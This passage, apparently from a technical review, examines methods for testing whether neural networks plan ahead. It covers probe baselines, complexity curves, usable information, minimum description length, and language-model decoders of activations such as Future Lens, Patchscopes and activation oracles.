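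A suitable baseline would be the same series of MLPs trained on a description of the prompt that doesn't come from the model under test, such as its length and word counts, or the activations of a much smaller language model. For training examples taken partway through a response, the baseline would also need the partial response. If the two curves levelled off at the same height, the original scores would be no evidence of planning. If the curve for the model's activations levelled off clearly higher, the activations would contain information that the baseline lacked, though that information might still be a better understanding of the question rather than a plan. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the activations they probed influence the response, which later researchers tested by altering activations in a similar setup.

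### Disagreements about complexity

The conclusions can change with the measure on the horizontal axis. These are hypervolumes that Pimentel and colleagues report for parts of speech:

| Measure of complexity | Basque, BERT | Basque, fastText | Marathi, BERT | Marathi, fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Rank | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

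In Basque, fastText leads only when complexity is measured by the nuclear norm, and in Marathi only when it is measured with shuffled labels. The differences are small enough to ignore in Basque but not in Marathi. The results depend on the measure partly because a limit on rank changes which functions the probe can represent, whereas a penalty on the nuclear norm only makes training less likely to produce some of them. Pimentel and colleagues call the evaluation of a probe's complexity "a very open problem".

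Like other weight penalties, the nuclear norm depends on the scale of the activations. If they were twice as large, a probe with half the norm would make the same predictions. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proposes that a family of probes meant to reveal existing structure should not be affected when someone rescales, rotates or shifts the activations. Limiting the rank or the number of hidden units meets this condition, unlike limiting the nuclear norm. Measuring codelength is another way to avoid choosing a limit. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes codelength as a joint measure of how accurately and how easily a probe can read out a variable.

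Parameter count is no better as a measure of computation. Bush and colleagues also trained linear probes on a whole layer to predict the agent's action 1 to 10 steps ahead. Each probe had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as a single-square probe, yet they beat the raw-board baseline only by a small margin. Most of the weights let the probes look at more squares, which didn't help them predict the order of the agent's moves. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent doesn't plan by storing a list of timed actions. That is probably right, but the result gives only one point on the curve of accuracy against complexity, and a nonlinear probe might have found such a list.

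The opposite error is more dangerous for a claim of lookahead, because simulation can take very few parameters. In the Rule 90 example, two hidden units were enough to predict four steps ahead. That probe would score as very simple on a shuffled-label test, since it can memorize almost nothing, and a tester who equated low complexity with readout would wrongly conclude that it was reading the future steps from the network.

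The raw-input curve reveals this error when the input already has a convenient form. A two-unit probe also succeeds on the raw Rule 90 cells, so c* is two units, and the success of an MLP of that size on the activations is no evidence of readout. The error is harder to detect with the moving discs of Brodjian and colleagues, because a small probe can forecast from stored positions and velocities but not from raw pixels. The two curves would therefore suggest readout even if the network never computed a future position. To expose the error, the tester could label each frame with where the discs would be after k steps if they had just turned left by 90 degrees. Those positions are also weighted sums of the present positions and velocities, so a linear probe should predict them about as well as the real future, although the network had no reason to compute them.

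## Measuring usable information instead of accuracy

Accuracy measures only how often a probe's top answer is right. A probe that gives the right square a probability of 51% scores the same as one that gives it 99%, and the score doesn't reflect how many labelled positions the probe needed for training. Several researchers have therefore proposed measuring a probe's results in bits, the unit of information.

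### The case for the strongest probe

One of these proposals, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020), rejects the usual advice to keep probes small. It argues that probing should estimate the mutual information between the activations and the target, and that researchers should therefore use the best-performing probe they can train.

Mutual information is a reduction in uncertainty. The uncertainty about a target Y is its entropy,

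H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

so a square that is equally likely to be any of four has an entropy of 2 bits. Write H(Y | h) for the uncertainty that remains for someone who sees the activations h and makes the best possible use of them. The mutual information is then

I(Y; h) = H(Y) − H(Y | h)

Nobody can compute H(Y | h) directly, because that would require the true probabilities. But every probe gives an upper limit on it. If the probe assigns the probability q(y | h) to each answer, its average loss is

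E[−log₂ q(y | h)] = H(Y | h) + KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. Subtracting the loss from H(Y) therefore gives a lower limit on the mutual information. In the example with four squares, a probe with a loss of 0.5 bits shows that the activations hold at least 1.5 bits about the target. A stronger probe with a loss of 0.3 bits shows that they hold at least 1.7.

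Hewitt and Liang asked whether an accurate probe shows that the activations encode a property or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because a probe can learn the task only to the extent that the activations contain the information. They also object to choosing probes for their selectivity, which favours probes that are bad at memorizing. They point out that memorizing is part of knowing a language, because speakers have to learn words.

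The argument has an awkward consequence, which they accept. The rule that a deeper layer can't add information about an image is an instance of the data-processing inequality, which holds for any function f:

I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

Activations are computed from the input, so they can't hold more information about the target than the input does. If different inputs always give different activations, some function can recover the input from the activations, so they can't hold less either. BERT's activations therefore contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself, and Pimentel and colleagues doubt whether probing makes sense as a scientific endeavour if it is defined as measuring this information.

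For a given lookahead target, a stronger probe brings the estimate closer to a value that is the same for every network that preserves the board, so the estimate is less informative about the network. A strong probe is still the right choice for showing that a layer lacks some information, such as the positions of the boxes.

### Control functions

Pimentel and colleagues put their estimates in context with a control function c, which removes something from the activations. The gain is the information that the removal destroys:

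G = I(Y; h) − I(Y; c(h))

Because c(h) contains nothing that h lacks, the gain is also the information that h adds about the target once c(h) is known. In the experiments, c reduced BERT's activations for a word to the word's identity, encoded either with fastText or as a one-hot vector. The gain therefore measured how much information the rest of the sentence added about the target.

For each estimate, they trained 50 MLPs and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. On parts of speech, BERT beat fastText in five of eleven languages, by at most 0.27 bits (in Korean, where the total entropy was 3.04 bits). In the other six, the estimated gain was negative, reaching −0.13 bits in Turkish. On grammatical relations, the gain was positive in every language, but at most 0.55 bits, or 12% of the entropy, in English.

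The true gain can't be negative, but estimates of it can be, because each comes from two imperfect probes. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) points out that the error is the difference between the two probes' KL terms, so it is small only if both probes fit their data about equally well. In Turkish, the probe on BERT apparently fitted worse than the probe on fastText. So even with the best of 50 MLPs, the results partly reflected how easy the information was to learn.

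Someone testing a Sokoban network could use a control function that keeps only the player's position. With perfect probes, the gain would measure how much the boxes and walls matter for where the player goes next. It would be the same for any network that preserves the board, because it depends only on the game and the player. Pimentel and colleagues likewise conclude that, with perfect probes, their own gains would describe language rather than BERT. They recommend measuring how easily information can be extracted, but don't propose a way to do it.

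### What a limited predictor can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, do propose one. Mutual information assumes the best possible use of the activations. They replace this with the best use that any predictor from a stated family V can make of them, where V might be all linear probes or all MLPs with two hidden units. The remaining uncertainty is

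H_V(Y | h) = inf E[−log₂ f[h](y)], over all f in V

where f[h](y) is the probability that the predictor f gives to the answer y, and "inf" is the lowest loss that predictors in the family can reach or approach. H_V(Y) is the lowest loss they can reach without the activations, which for ordinary probes means always giving each answer its overall frequency. The usable information is

I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

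The family has to include predictors that ignore the activations, which ensures that usable information is never negative.

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains linear predictors of a continuous quantity, with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, usable information equals R² multiplied by the variance of the target. The R² scores for Rayworld, the world of moving discs, therefore already measured usable information on a different scale.

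Usable information doesn't obey the data-processing inequality, so processing data can increase it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Decrypting it adds no mutual information, because a reader with unlimited computing power could have broken the code. But decryption does add usable information for a reader who couldn't, and who had almost none before. Similarly, a network that simulates a game and stores the result increases the information that a linear probe can use.

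To estimate usable information, a tester trains a probe from the family and measures its loss on held-out data. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of such estimates. The bound is larger for richer families and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N examples, so halving it takes about four times as much data. Their proof assumes that the examples are independent, but successive positions in a game are not, so a cautious tester would use the number of games as N instead of the number of positions.

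### Information beyond the input

The definition can also be made conditional on a baseline B, such as the raw input. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, define the information that the activations add as

I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h)

The estimate of usable information is the difference between the losses of two probes. One reads the baseline and the activations, and the other reads the baseline and a list of zeros.

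This differs from subtracting the score of a probe trained on the input from the score of one trained on the activations. Suppose the player is equally likely to end up top left, top right, bottom left or bottom right. A linear probe on the board can tell left from right but not top from bottom. A late layer no longer stores left or right but does store top or bottom. Each source gives a linear probe 1 bit, so subtracting one score from the other gives 0, which suggests the network contributed nothing. A probe with both sources gets 2 bits, so the activations add 1 bit beyond the board.

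Hewitt and colleagues used the method to test Hewitt and Liang's suggestion that linear probes for part of speech do better on ELMo's first layer than on its second because words are easier to recognize in the first layer. Simply subtracting a baseline that identified the word gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. When the probes also received the baseline, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the gap disappeared. In RoBERTa, a later BERT-style model, the part-of-speech information that the word alone doesn't supply also lasted into deeper layers than simple subtraction had suggested.

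Hewitt and colleagues start from the same inequality as Pimentel and colleagues but conclude that mutual information is the wrong thing to estimate, because it puts no limit on the computation needed to get from the activations to the answer. They treat the choice of V, the family of functions a probe may use, as a hypothesis about how the network stores the target. They take no position on which family is correct.

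### The ring of cells in bits

The Rule 90 example shows how much usable information depends on V. The target is the value of a cell four steps ahead, which is the XOR of two present cells, a and b. One network copies its sixteen input cells, and the other also computes and stores a XOR b.

| Measure | Copying network | Network that stores the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 1 bit |
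| Usable information, linear | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Linear, beyond the input | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Usable information, two hidden units | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Two hidden units, beyond the input | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The target is 0 or 1 equally often, so its entropy is 1 bit. Both networks' activations determine it completely, so the mutual information is 1 bit for each. The best linear predictor on the copied cells always gives a probability of one half. Its loss is 1 bit per label, equal to the entropy, so it extracts no usable information. If the network stores the answer in an activation, increasing a linear predictor's weight on that activation can bring its loss arbitrarily close to 0.

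An MLP with two hidden units predicts the target perfectly from the input, so activations can't add usable information, even if the network has computed the answer and stored it. Conditional usable information measures only what the predictors in V could not have computed themselves, so the tester again needs probes smaller than c*.

A network can also show a gain of 1 bit without any lookahead. If the copying network contained the single untrained unit that let a linear probe compute the XOR, its linear usable information beyond the input would rise from 0 bits to 1, the same as for a network that stores the answer. A tester who measures bits therefore needs random copies and labels from altered rules just as much as one who measures accuracy.

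Small differences in the family V can also change the amount of usable information, even between two families that a paper could describe as "linear". Logistic regression gets 0 bits from the two cells, although the linear rule that outputs 1 whenever a + b is at least 1 is right 75% of the time. Suppose V instead contains rules that draw a straight boundary and give any fixed probability on each side. With the same boundary as the rule above, the target is always 0 on the side where both cells are 0, and it is 1 in two-thirds of the cases on the other side. This leaves 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.69 bits of uncertainty, so the usable information is 0.31 bits.

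### Counting the bits needed to send the labels

Usable information assumes that the tester finds the best predictor in the family, however many examples that takes. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) instead uses a measure that penalizes a probe for needing more examples to learn.

Alice has a set of activations with their labels, and Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both had the same trained probe, a label that the probe gives probability p would take −log₂ p bits, so labels it predicted confidently and correctly would take almost none. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so Alice's message needs extra bits to make up for it. The total length of the message is called the codelength.

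With a variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights and then the labels. The two agree beforehand on a distribution α over possible weights. Training finds a second distribution, β, and the codelength is

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p_θ(y_i | h_i)], with the weights θ drawn from β

The first term is the number of bits needed to send the weights, and the second is the number needed to send the labels. If a weight can vary widely without harming the predictions, Alice can send it less precisely, which takes fewer bits. Training minimizes the sum, so it removes units from the probe if their weights take more bits to send than they save on the labels.

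With an online code, Alice never sends the weights. The two agree on the type of probe, the random seed and the training procedure, and divide the labels into blocks that end at t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S. Alice sends the first block without a probe, at log₂ K bits per label for K possible answers. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the second. They retrain on everything sent so far, encode the third, and continue in this way:

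L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_{i+1} | their activations), for i = 1 to S − 1

where p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i labels.

Suppose there are 1,024 binary labels, in blocks that end at 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. One probe predicts perfectly once it has seen 64 labels. Another learns nothing until it has seen 512 and then also predicts perfectly. The costs in bits are:

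| Labels | Probe that needs 64 examples | Probe that needs 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 64 | 64 |
| 65–128 | 0 | 64 |
| 129–256 | 0 | 128 |
| 257–512 | 0 | 256 |
| 513–1,024 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 64 | 512 |

Both probes reach 100% accuracy, but the second probe's code is eight times as long. Sending the labels without a probe would take 1,024 bits.

Neither final probe leaves any uncertainty about the labels, so the 64 and 512 bits come entirely from learning. Voita and Titov suggest using this part of the online code as the size of the model. It equals the total code length minus the final probe's loss on all the data. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) supports this by proving that the same difference can serve as an upper bound on the description length of a trained network's parameters.

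Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. ELMo's layer 0 represents each word without its context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, part of speech | Accuracy, control task | Online code, part of speech | Online code, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
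| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the random labels needed a much longer code. The variational code gave the same ordering. For layer 0, it also cut the probe's two hidden layers to 33 and 49 units on the part-of-speech labels, compared with 214 and 137 on the random ones. Across ten combinations of probe depth and width, accuracy on layer 0 led to the wrong conclusion in eight, while codelength led to the right one in all ten. Codelength also clearly separated layers 1 and 2 with every random seed, whereas accuracy sometimes reversed their order.

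They also compared ELMo to a copy with random weights above layer 0. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, accuracy on layer 1 was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the random one, and the online codes were 192 and 294 kilobits. Codelength separates the two much better than accuracy does. But the code for layer 0 was 462 kilobits, so randomly mixing neighbouring words was enough to shorten it by more than a third. A code shorter than the one for the raw input therefore isn't evidence that training taught the network anything about the target.

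A tester who applies the online code to game data should keep each game within one block, for the same reason that she splits training and test data by game.

### Dependence on data and on the learner

*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) compares these measures on a single graph, the loss-data curve, which plots a probe's held-out loss against the number of training examples. Ordinary probing measures the loss at one dataset size. Mutual information corresponds to the level the curve approaches with unlimited data and a sufficiently expressive probe, and codelength corresponds to the area under the curve up to the size of the dataset. If the curves for two networks cross, their ranking depends on how much data the tester has.

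Their theoretical example is a parity task, like the ring of cells. One representation is the raw bits, and the other is a single bit that gives the right answer most of the time. The raw bits could stand for a network that copies the board, and the single bit for one that stores only a rough forecast.

Suppose there are sixteen cells and the forecast is wrong 10% of the time. A probe that has learned this error rate needs an average of 0.47 bits to encode each label, however many labels there are. A learner that starts from the sixteen cells and assigns equal probability to every possible parity needs 1 bit for each label that can't be predicted from earlier ones, and at most sixteen such labels are enough to identify the parity. The forecast therefore gives the shorter code only when there are fewer than about 35 labels. Beyond that, the copied cells give the shorter code, and the network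 that looks ahead scores worse than the one that doesn't.

Rankings also change with the amount of data. With 461 part-of-speech examples, Whitney and colleagues found that ELMo's layer 0 had the shortest code, 12% shorter than layer 1's. With 474,838 examples, layer 1's code was 43% shorter than layer 0's. They propose fixing a loss in advance and counting how many examples a probe needs to reach it. At their chosen loss of 0.1, layer 1 needed about 238,000 examples and layer 2 about 475,000, while layer 0 never reached it. If no representation reaches the chosen loss, the method reports that the data are insufficient instead of selecting a best representation.

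They suggest setting the threshold at the loss that a large model reaches on the raw input. This suits tests for lookahead well. A tester could train a large model on the board alone, use its loss as the threshold, and count how many games a small probe needs to reach that loss from the activations and, separately, from the board.

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, make the dependence on data part of the definition. They model the probe as an agent with prior beliefs about the weights, and measure how much the activations reduce its loss after it has seen N examples. Their measure starts at 0 and, under some technical conditions, approaches the usable information for the agent's family as the data grows without limit, whereas codelength keeps growing with the dataset. It can also be negative. With few examples of English grammatical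 relations, activations from BERT and similar models made the probe's predictions worse than using no activations, because the probe overfitted their many dimensions, while fastText improved the predictions. A negative result from a whole layer of a game-playing network may likewise mean only that the tester needs more games.

Pimentel and Cotterell also reject the conclusion in *Pareto Probing* that parts of speech are too easy a task. The complexity curves in that paper were flat, but the curves against data size show that parts of speech are hard to learn from a few examples.

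The learner's starting assumptions matter as much as the amount of data. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that online codelength depends on the learning algorithm, although it includes no explicit penalty for complexity. On the copying ring network, a learner restricted to XORs of two cells has 120 pairs to choose from. If it initially gives each pair equal weight, its total codelength is at most log₂ 120, or about 7 bits, for any number of labels. For a learner that allows for all 65,536 sets of cells, the limit is 16 bits. An MLP trained by gradient descent would probably need far more. Voita and Titov's codes were stable across sizes of one kind of probe, but that doesn't show that they would be stable across learners as different as these.

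The copying network computes nothing, yet its code is only 7 bits long. A short code therefore shows that the target is easy to extract, which can be true even if the network doesn't look ahead. Like control tasks with random labels, codelength penalizes a probe for memorizing but hardly penalizes it for finding a simple rule of the game. *Before the Choice* (2026) raises the same possibility for language models, that a signal about alternative future paths may come from a decoder that has learned to reconstruct them.

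A tester should therefore compare codelengths, just as with accuracies, between probes trained on the activations and probes trained on the raw board, and between the real rules and altered ones.

### Measurements on future states

Researchers who probe for future states still mostly report accuracy. They still use the online code to probe for present properties, as in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025), but the studies of future states that come closest to these methods use only parts of them.

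*Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes on language models to predict the token k places ahead. On general text, the probes' top-five accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens, it was indistinguishable from that of a baseline that used only token frequency, in every layer of all three models. That baseline is the best predictor without activations, so its loss estimates H_V(Y). Subtracting the probe's loss from the baseline's would give the linear usable information at each distance, with no further training. To measure what the activations add beyond the input, both the probe and the baseline would also need the preceding text as input.

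*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) estimated mutual information instead. It compressed a model's activations for the beginning of a text into short codes, did the same for its final-layer activations at later positions, and measured how much one set of codes revealed about the other. Probes had been inconclusive on text from an artificial grammar with 32 tokens. Two-layer MLPs predicted only the immediate next token clearly better than chance, and their error in predicting later activations barely changed with distance. Comparing codes avoids the choice of a probe, but when a model reads its own earlier output, its later activations depend on earlier ones even if it never looks ahead. The result also depends on what information the compression keeps.

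*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) comes closest to conditional probing on a future outcome. It studied a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. Probes read the activations 48 tokens into the model's reasoning and predicted whether its eventual answer would be correct. On 412 held-out answers that the model had not yet stated, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758. Surface features of the text gave 0.515, barely above chance, so the activations seemed to add 0.243. But a classifier that used the words of the prompt and of the same 48 tokens reached 0.641, which cut the advantage to 0.118, with a confidence interval from 0.032 to 0.206. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so the estimates are rough, and the paper acknowledges that the activations don't outperform every possible classifier of the visible text. How much a network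 seems to add beyond its input depends on how well the baseline uses that input, and word counts are a weak baseline for written text.

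## Using a language model as the probe

Some researchers decode activations with a whole language model, which can answer in words and needs no fixed list of possible answers. Unlike a small probe, it has enough compute to simulate another network step by step, because it runs a full forward pass for every token it writes. If it can recover the original text from the activations, it can predict what comes next by continuing that text itself.

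### Continuing a text from one hidden state

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked how much a single hidden state (the activations at one token and one layer) reveals about later tokens. They used GPT-J-6B, an open 28-layer model from 2021.

One decoder was a linear probe that used the 4,096 activations at one token to predict the final-layer activations several tokens later. GPT-J's own output stage then converted that prediction into a token. A variant predicted the token directly.

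Another method copied the hidden state into a new context. GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The researchers saved the hidden state at "in" and ran GPT-J on a generic prompt such as "Tell me something about". At the last token of that prompt, they replaced the hidden state in the same layer with the saved one and let the model continue. They also trained a prompt made of ten artificial token vectors, adjusting the vectors but not GPT-J's weights until the model's predictions after the replacement resembled its original ones.

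Accuracy is how often the decoder's top token matched GPT-J's own:

| Decoder | Numbers trained per layer | Second token ahead, layer 14 | Fourth token ahead, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, to the vocabulary | 206 million | about 25% | 14.7% |
| Linear, to a later hidden state | 17 million | about 25% | 15.8% |
| Generic prompt | 0 | about 20% | 36.5% |
| Learned prompt | 41,000 | over 48% | 46.9% |

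The approximate figures average separate scores for short and long tokens. A model that used only counts of adjacent token pairs scored 20.1% on the second token. For names that span several tokens, the learned prompt scored 44%, 42% and 37% on the second, third and fourth tokens.

The linear probes get worse with distance, while the generic prompts seem to get better. The hidden state is the same at every distance, so it can't explain an improvement. The prompt methods probably improve because they also receive the tokens GPT-J generated in between. To predict the fourth token, the decoder has the hidden state and the first three tokens, and a language model can predict "City" after "New York" with little other information. Part of the rise may come from comparing layer 14 with the best layer, but neither the linear probes nor the pair counts control for the decoder's own ability to continue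 text.

The learned prompt was right 95% of the time when GPT-J was at least 90% confident of its next token, and 26% of the time when its confidence was below 30%. Pal and colleagues suggest trusting the decoded tokens more in passages where the model is confident. But any good language model would continue those passages in the same way.

### Asking questions about activations

In 2024, Ghandeharioun and colleagues generalized the transplant into a method called Patchscopes. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tester inserts one hidden state into a prompt designed to bring out a particular fact, such as "The name of the city is". If the decoder is a copy of the network under study, it needs no training. It could compute future moves itself in the layers above the insertion, and again in each later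 pass as it writes its answer.

One researcher used Patchscopes on activations from just before a new paragraph, decoded the paragraph's topic and took this as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, reject that inference. They argue that if a model only ever wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of its future tokens, although the task needs no planning. The objection is even stronger when the decoder is a language model, because it could detect from the activations that the numbers rise by two and then compute the later ones itself.

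LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a decoder to answer questions about activations. The decoder receives every token's hidden state from one layer and a question, such as what tone the assistant uses. With every token's hidden state, the decoder can reconstruct the text much more easily.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such decoders on a wider range of tasks. Their oracle reads a question that contains placeholder tokens. After its second layer, it adds an activation vector v from the other model to its own hidden state h at each placeholder:

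h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The vector keeps its direction but takes on the length of h. Nearly all the oracle's layers then remain available for computing an answer.

In about 600,000 of the roughly one million training examples, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it received. Karvonen and colleagues kept the two sets of tokens separate so that the oracle would have to rely on information in the activations. But the activations could contain information about the earlier text, which the oracle could then continue. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) similarly note that the model under study didn't write the ordinary documents used for training, so an oracle can predict how they continue from the prior text without learning much about the model.

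*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that trains two language models together, without training on questions. A verbalizer receives one activation vector in place of a token and describes it in words, and a reconstructor predicts the vector from that description. Training minimizes the squared distance between the original vector and the reconstruction.

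Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied this to Claude Opus 4.6 at the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description mentioned a rabbit, and the model then used "rabbit" as its rhyme. The training objective gives some protection against invented details, because they should make the vector harder to recover. But the verbalizer started as a copy of Opus 4.6 and first learned to summarize the text so far, so it could have recovered the carrot and "grab it" from the vector and computed the rhyme itself. The reconstructor consists of the same model's earlier layers, and might be able to rebuild the vector without the word "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the descriptions often contain false details, and they tested this one separately by steering the model toward another rhyme.

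### What the decoder can answer without activations

A copy of the model that receives the same text could in principle work out anything the activations contain, since the activations are computed from that text.

Li and colleagues tested whether decoders provide privileged information, meaning information that someone could get by inspecting the network but not by prompting it. They started with factual questions in six categories, such as a country's currency, that earlier researchers had used to evaluate these methods. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the decoder's base model the original text and the question, without activations. The average accuracies were:

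| Decoder | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes did worst even though it had many attempts. The researchers inserted the hidden state into each layer of the decoder in turn and counted a success if any output contained the answer. With activations from layer 15 and a single insertion, Llama's accuracy was between 0.06 and 0.16 in every category.

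They next trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from layer 15 of Llama, and gave only this reconstruction to an ordinary Llama. When the reconstruction could use every token's activations, average accuracy was again 0.64. This shows that a decoder could succeed on these questions just by reconstructing the text, though it doesn't prove that the LatentQA decoder does so.

In their last experiments, they trained a network on biographies of invented people, so that it contained facts the decoder lacked. They then gave the network a person's name and asked the decoder about that person's country, favourite food and four other attributes. When the attributes were typical for someone with that name, the LatentQA decoder averaged 0.33 and the text-only model 0.15. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, the decoder's average fell below 0.04. Its answers then matched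 the typical attributes more often than the shuffled ones the network had learned.

With made-up countries and foods, all the decoders scored zero. That result is less damaging, because the decoder would have had to produce names it had never seen. The reverse experiment is more worrying, because the researchers trained the decoder, but not the network, on information about the invented people. The LatentQA decoder scored between 0.12 and 0.45, although the network's activations couldn't have contained the answers. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but a decoder that fills in what it has learned about a person could also fill in how a familiar kind of text usually continues.

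### Tests with the answer missing from the prompt

Karvonen and colleagues responded to this objection by building their own version of the shuffled test, using biographies of 100 invented people. They trained each oracle only on the original model, then applied it to a copy that had learned the biographies. On open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full amount. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35% and varied little with the amount of oracle training. These scores are low, but they note that linear probes reached only 25% on a related dataset.

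They also tested models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Since neither the prompt nor the oracle's training contained the secret, the oracle must have gotten some information from the activations. But fine-tuning had stored these secrets in the weights as facts and habits, and the models had learned not to say the secret word at all. The results counter the objection that oracles can only recover the prompt, but they don't show that an oracle can read a future that the network has computed.

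Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) came closer to testing this in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. They asked oracles for the Qwen3 models about reasoning still in progress. The oracle had an F1 score of about 38% at predicting the next tokens, compared with 29.8% for a language model that read only the tokens at the chosen positions. It scored about 45% at recovering the previous tokens, compared with 19.5% for the language model. The oracle's advantage was about three times as large for previous tokens as for next tokens. Even the smaller advantage may come from knowing more of the past, because activations carry information from earlier text that the language model didn't receive.

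The researchers also asked the oracle why the model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific. After they removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, roughly 100 out of 2,300 remained, or about 5%. Those cases are some evidence that the oracle drew on information beyond the text, though another model or a person might have found clues in the text that this language model missed.

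In another experiment, they collected 54 short passages that each appeared in two versions of a problem, one complete and one with necessary information missing. The passage's tokens were the same in both versions, but the earlier text and the activations differed. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. Bauer and colleagues give a reason for caution about such results, which is that Qwen oracles often answer "No" whatever the question, and this can hide a difference in the probabilities they assign. On one task, an oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83.

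Bauer and colleagues redesigned the training questions to address text recovery. They had another language model split a chain of reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. These questions raised the oracle's score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and further changes raised it to 0.435. The questions are a sensible way to make continuation less useful, but they rely on one language model's judgement of what another could infer. The improved oracles still often invent details.

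### Why limiting the decoder's size doesn't work

In *Future Lens*, the learned prompt has about 400 times fewer trained parameters than the smaller linear probe, so it would appear far to the left on a complexity curve. But it uses all of GPT-J's six billion weights. Patchscopes trains nothing, so its complexity would be zero. Counting trained parameters measures how much the decoder has to learn about the task, not how much it can compute. Codelength has the same weakness, because a model that can already continue text needs few examples to learn the task.

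Using a smaller language model as the decoder doesn't solve the problem either, because a decoder has to read the activations before it can reason about them. When Li and colleagues trained a Ministral decoder to read Llama's activations, its average accuracy on the factual questions was 0.08, compared with 0.64 for a Llama decoder of about the same size. If a smaller decoder failed, a tester couldn't tell whether it was too weak to simulate the future or bad at reading another model's activations.

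Limiting how much the decoder may write is more useful. If it has to choose among four possible endings with a single token, it can't write out the story first. It can still compute within its layers, so the limit makes simulation harder but doesn't rule it out.

### Checks that suit these decoders

The basic control is a raw-input baseline, in which the same language model trains on the same questions but reads all the preceding text (and, for *Future Lens*, the tokens in between) instead of the activations. The choice of text matters. When Jakkli and colleagues gave a language model only the tokens near a change of reasoning, it explained none of 181 cases correctly, but it explained 51 when they added the user's prompt.

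The comparison is unfair if the text-only model is an exact copy of the network and can write freely. It could reproduce the network's continuation, and no decoder could beat that. The decoder and the text-only model should therefore both answer in a single token.

The tester should also ask the same question with activations from an unrelated prompt. If the decoder still gives the original answer, it must have got it from the question or its training. The tester can also leave the activations out altogether. Jakkli and colleagues did this with questions about topics that Qwen3 censors, and the oracle gave the censored facts more readily without activations than with them. For *Future Lens*, the tester would keep the tokens "New York" and insert a hidden state from a recipe. If the model still wrote "City", the saved hidden state had contributed little. If the answer changes with the activations,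 the decoder is using them, but perhaps only to recover the text.

The strictest check uses a future that the decoder can't infer from the prompt, so the network has to have learned something that the decoder hasn't. Nainani and colleagues exclude from their counts any planned word that already appears in the prompt, because the model might only be attending to the earlier occurrence. That is a sensible minimum, but it still counts words that the decoder could infer. For example, any competent language model can infer "York" from the prompt about Madison Square Garden, even though the word doesn't appear there.

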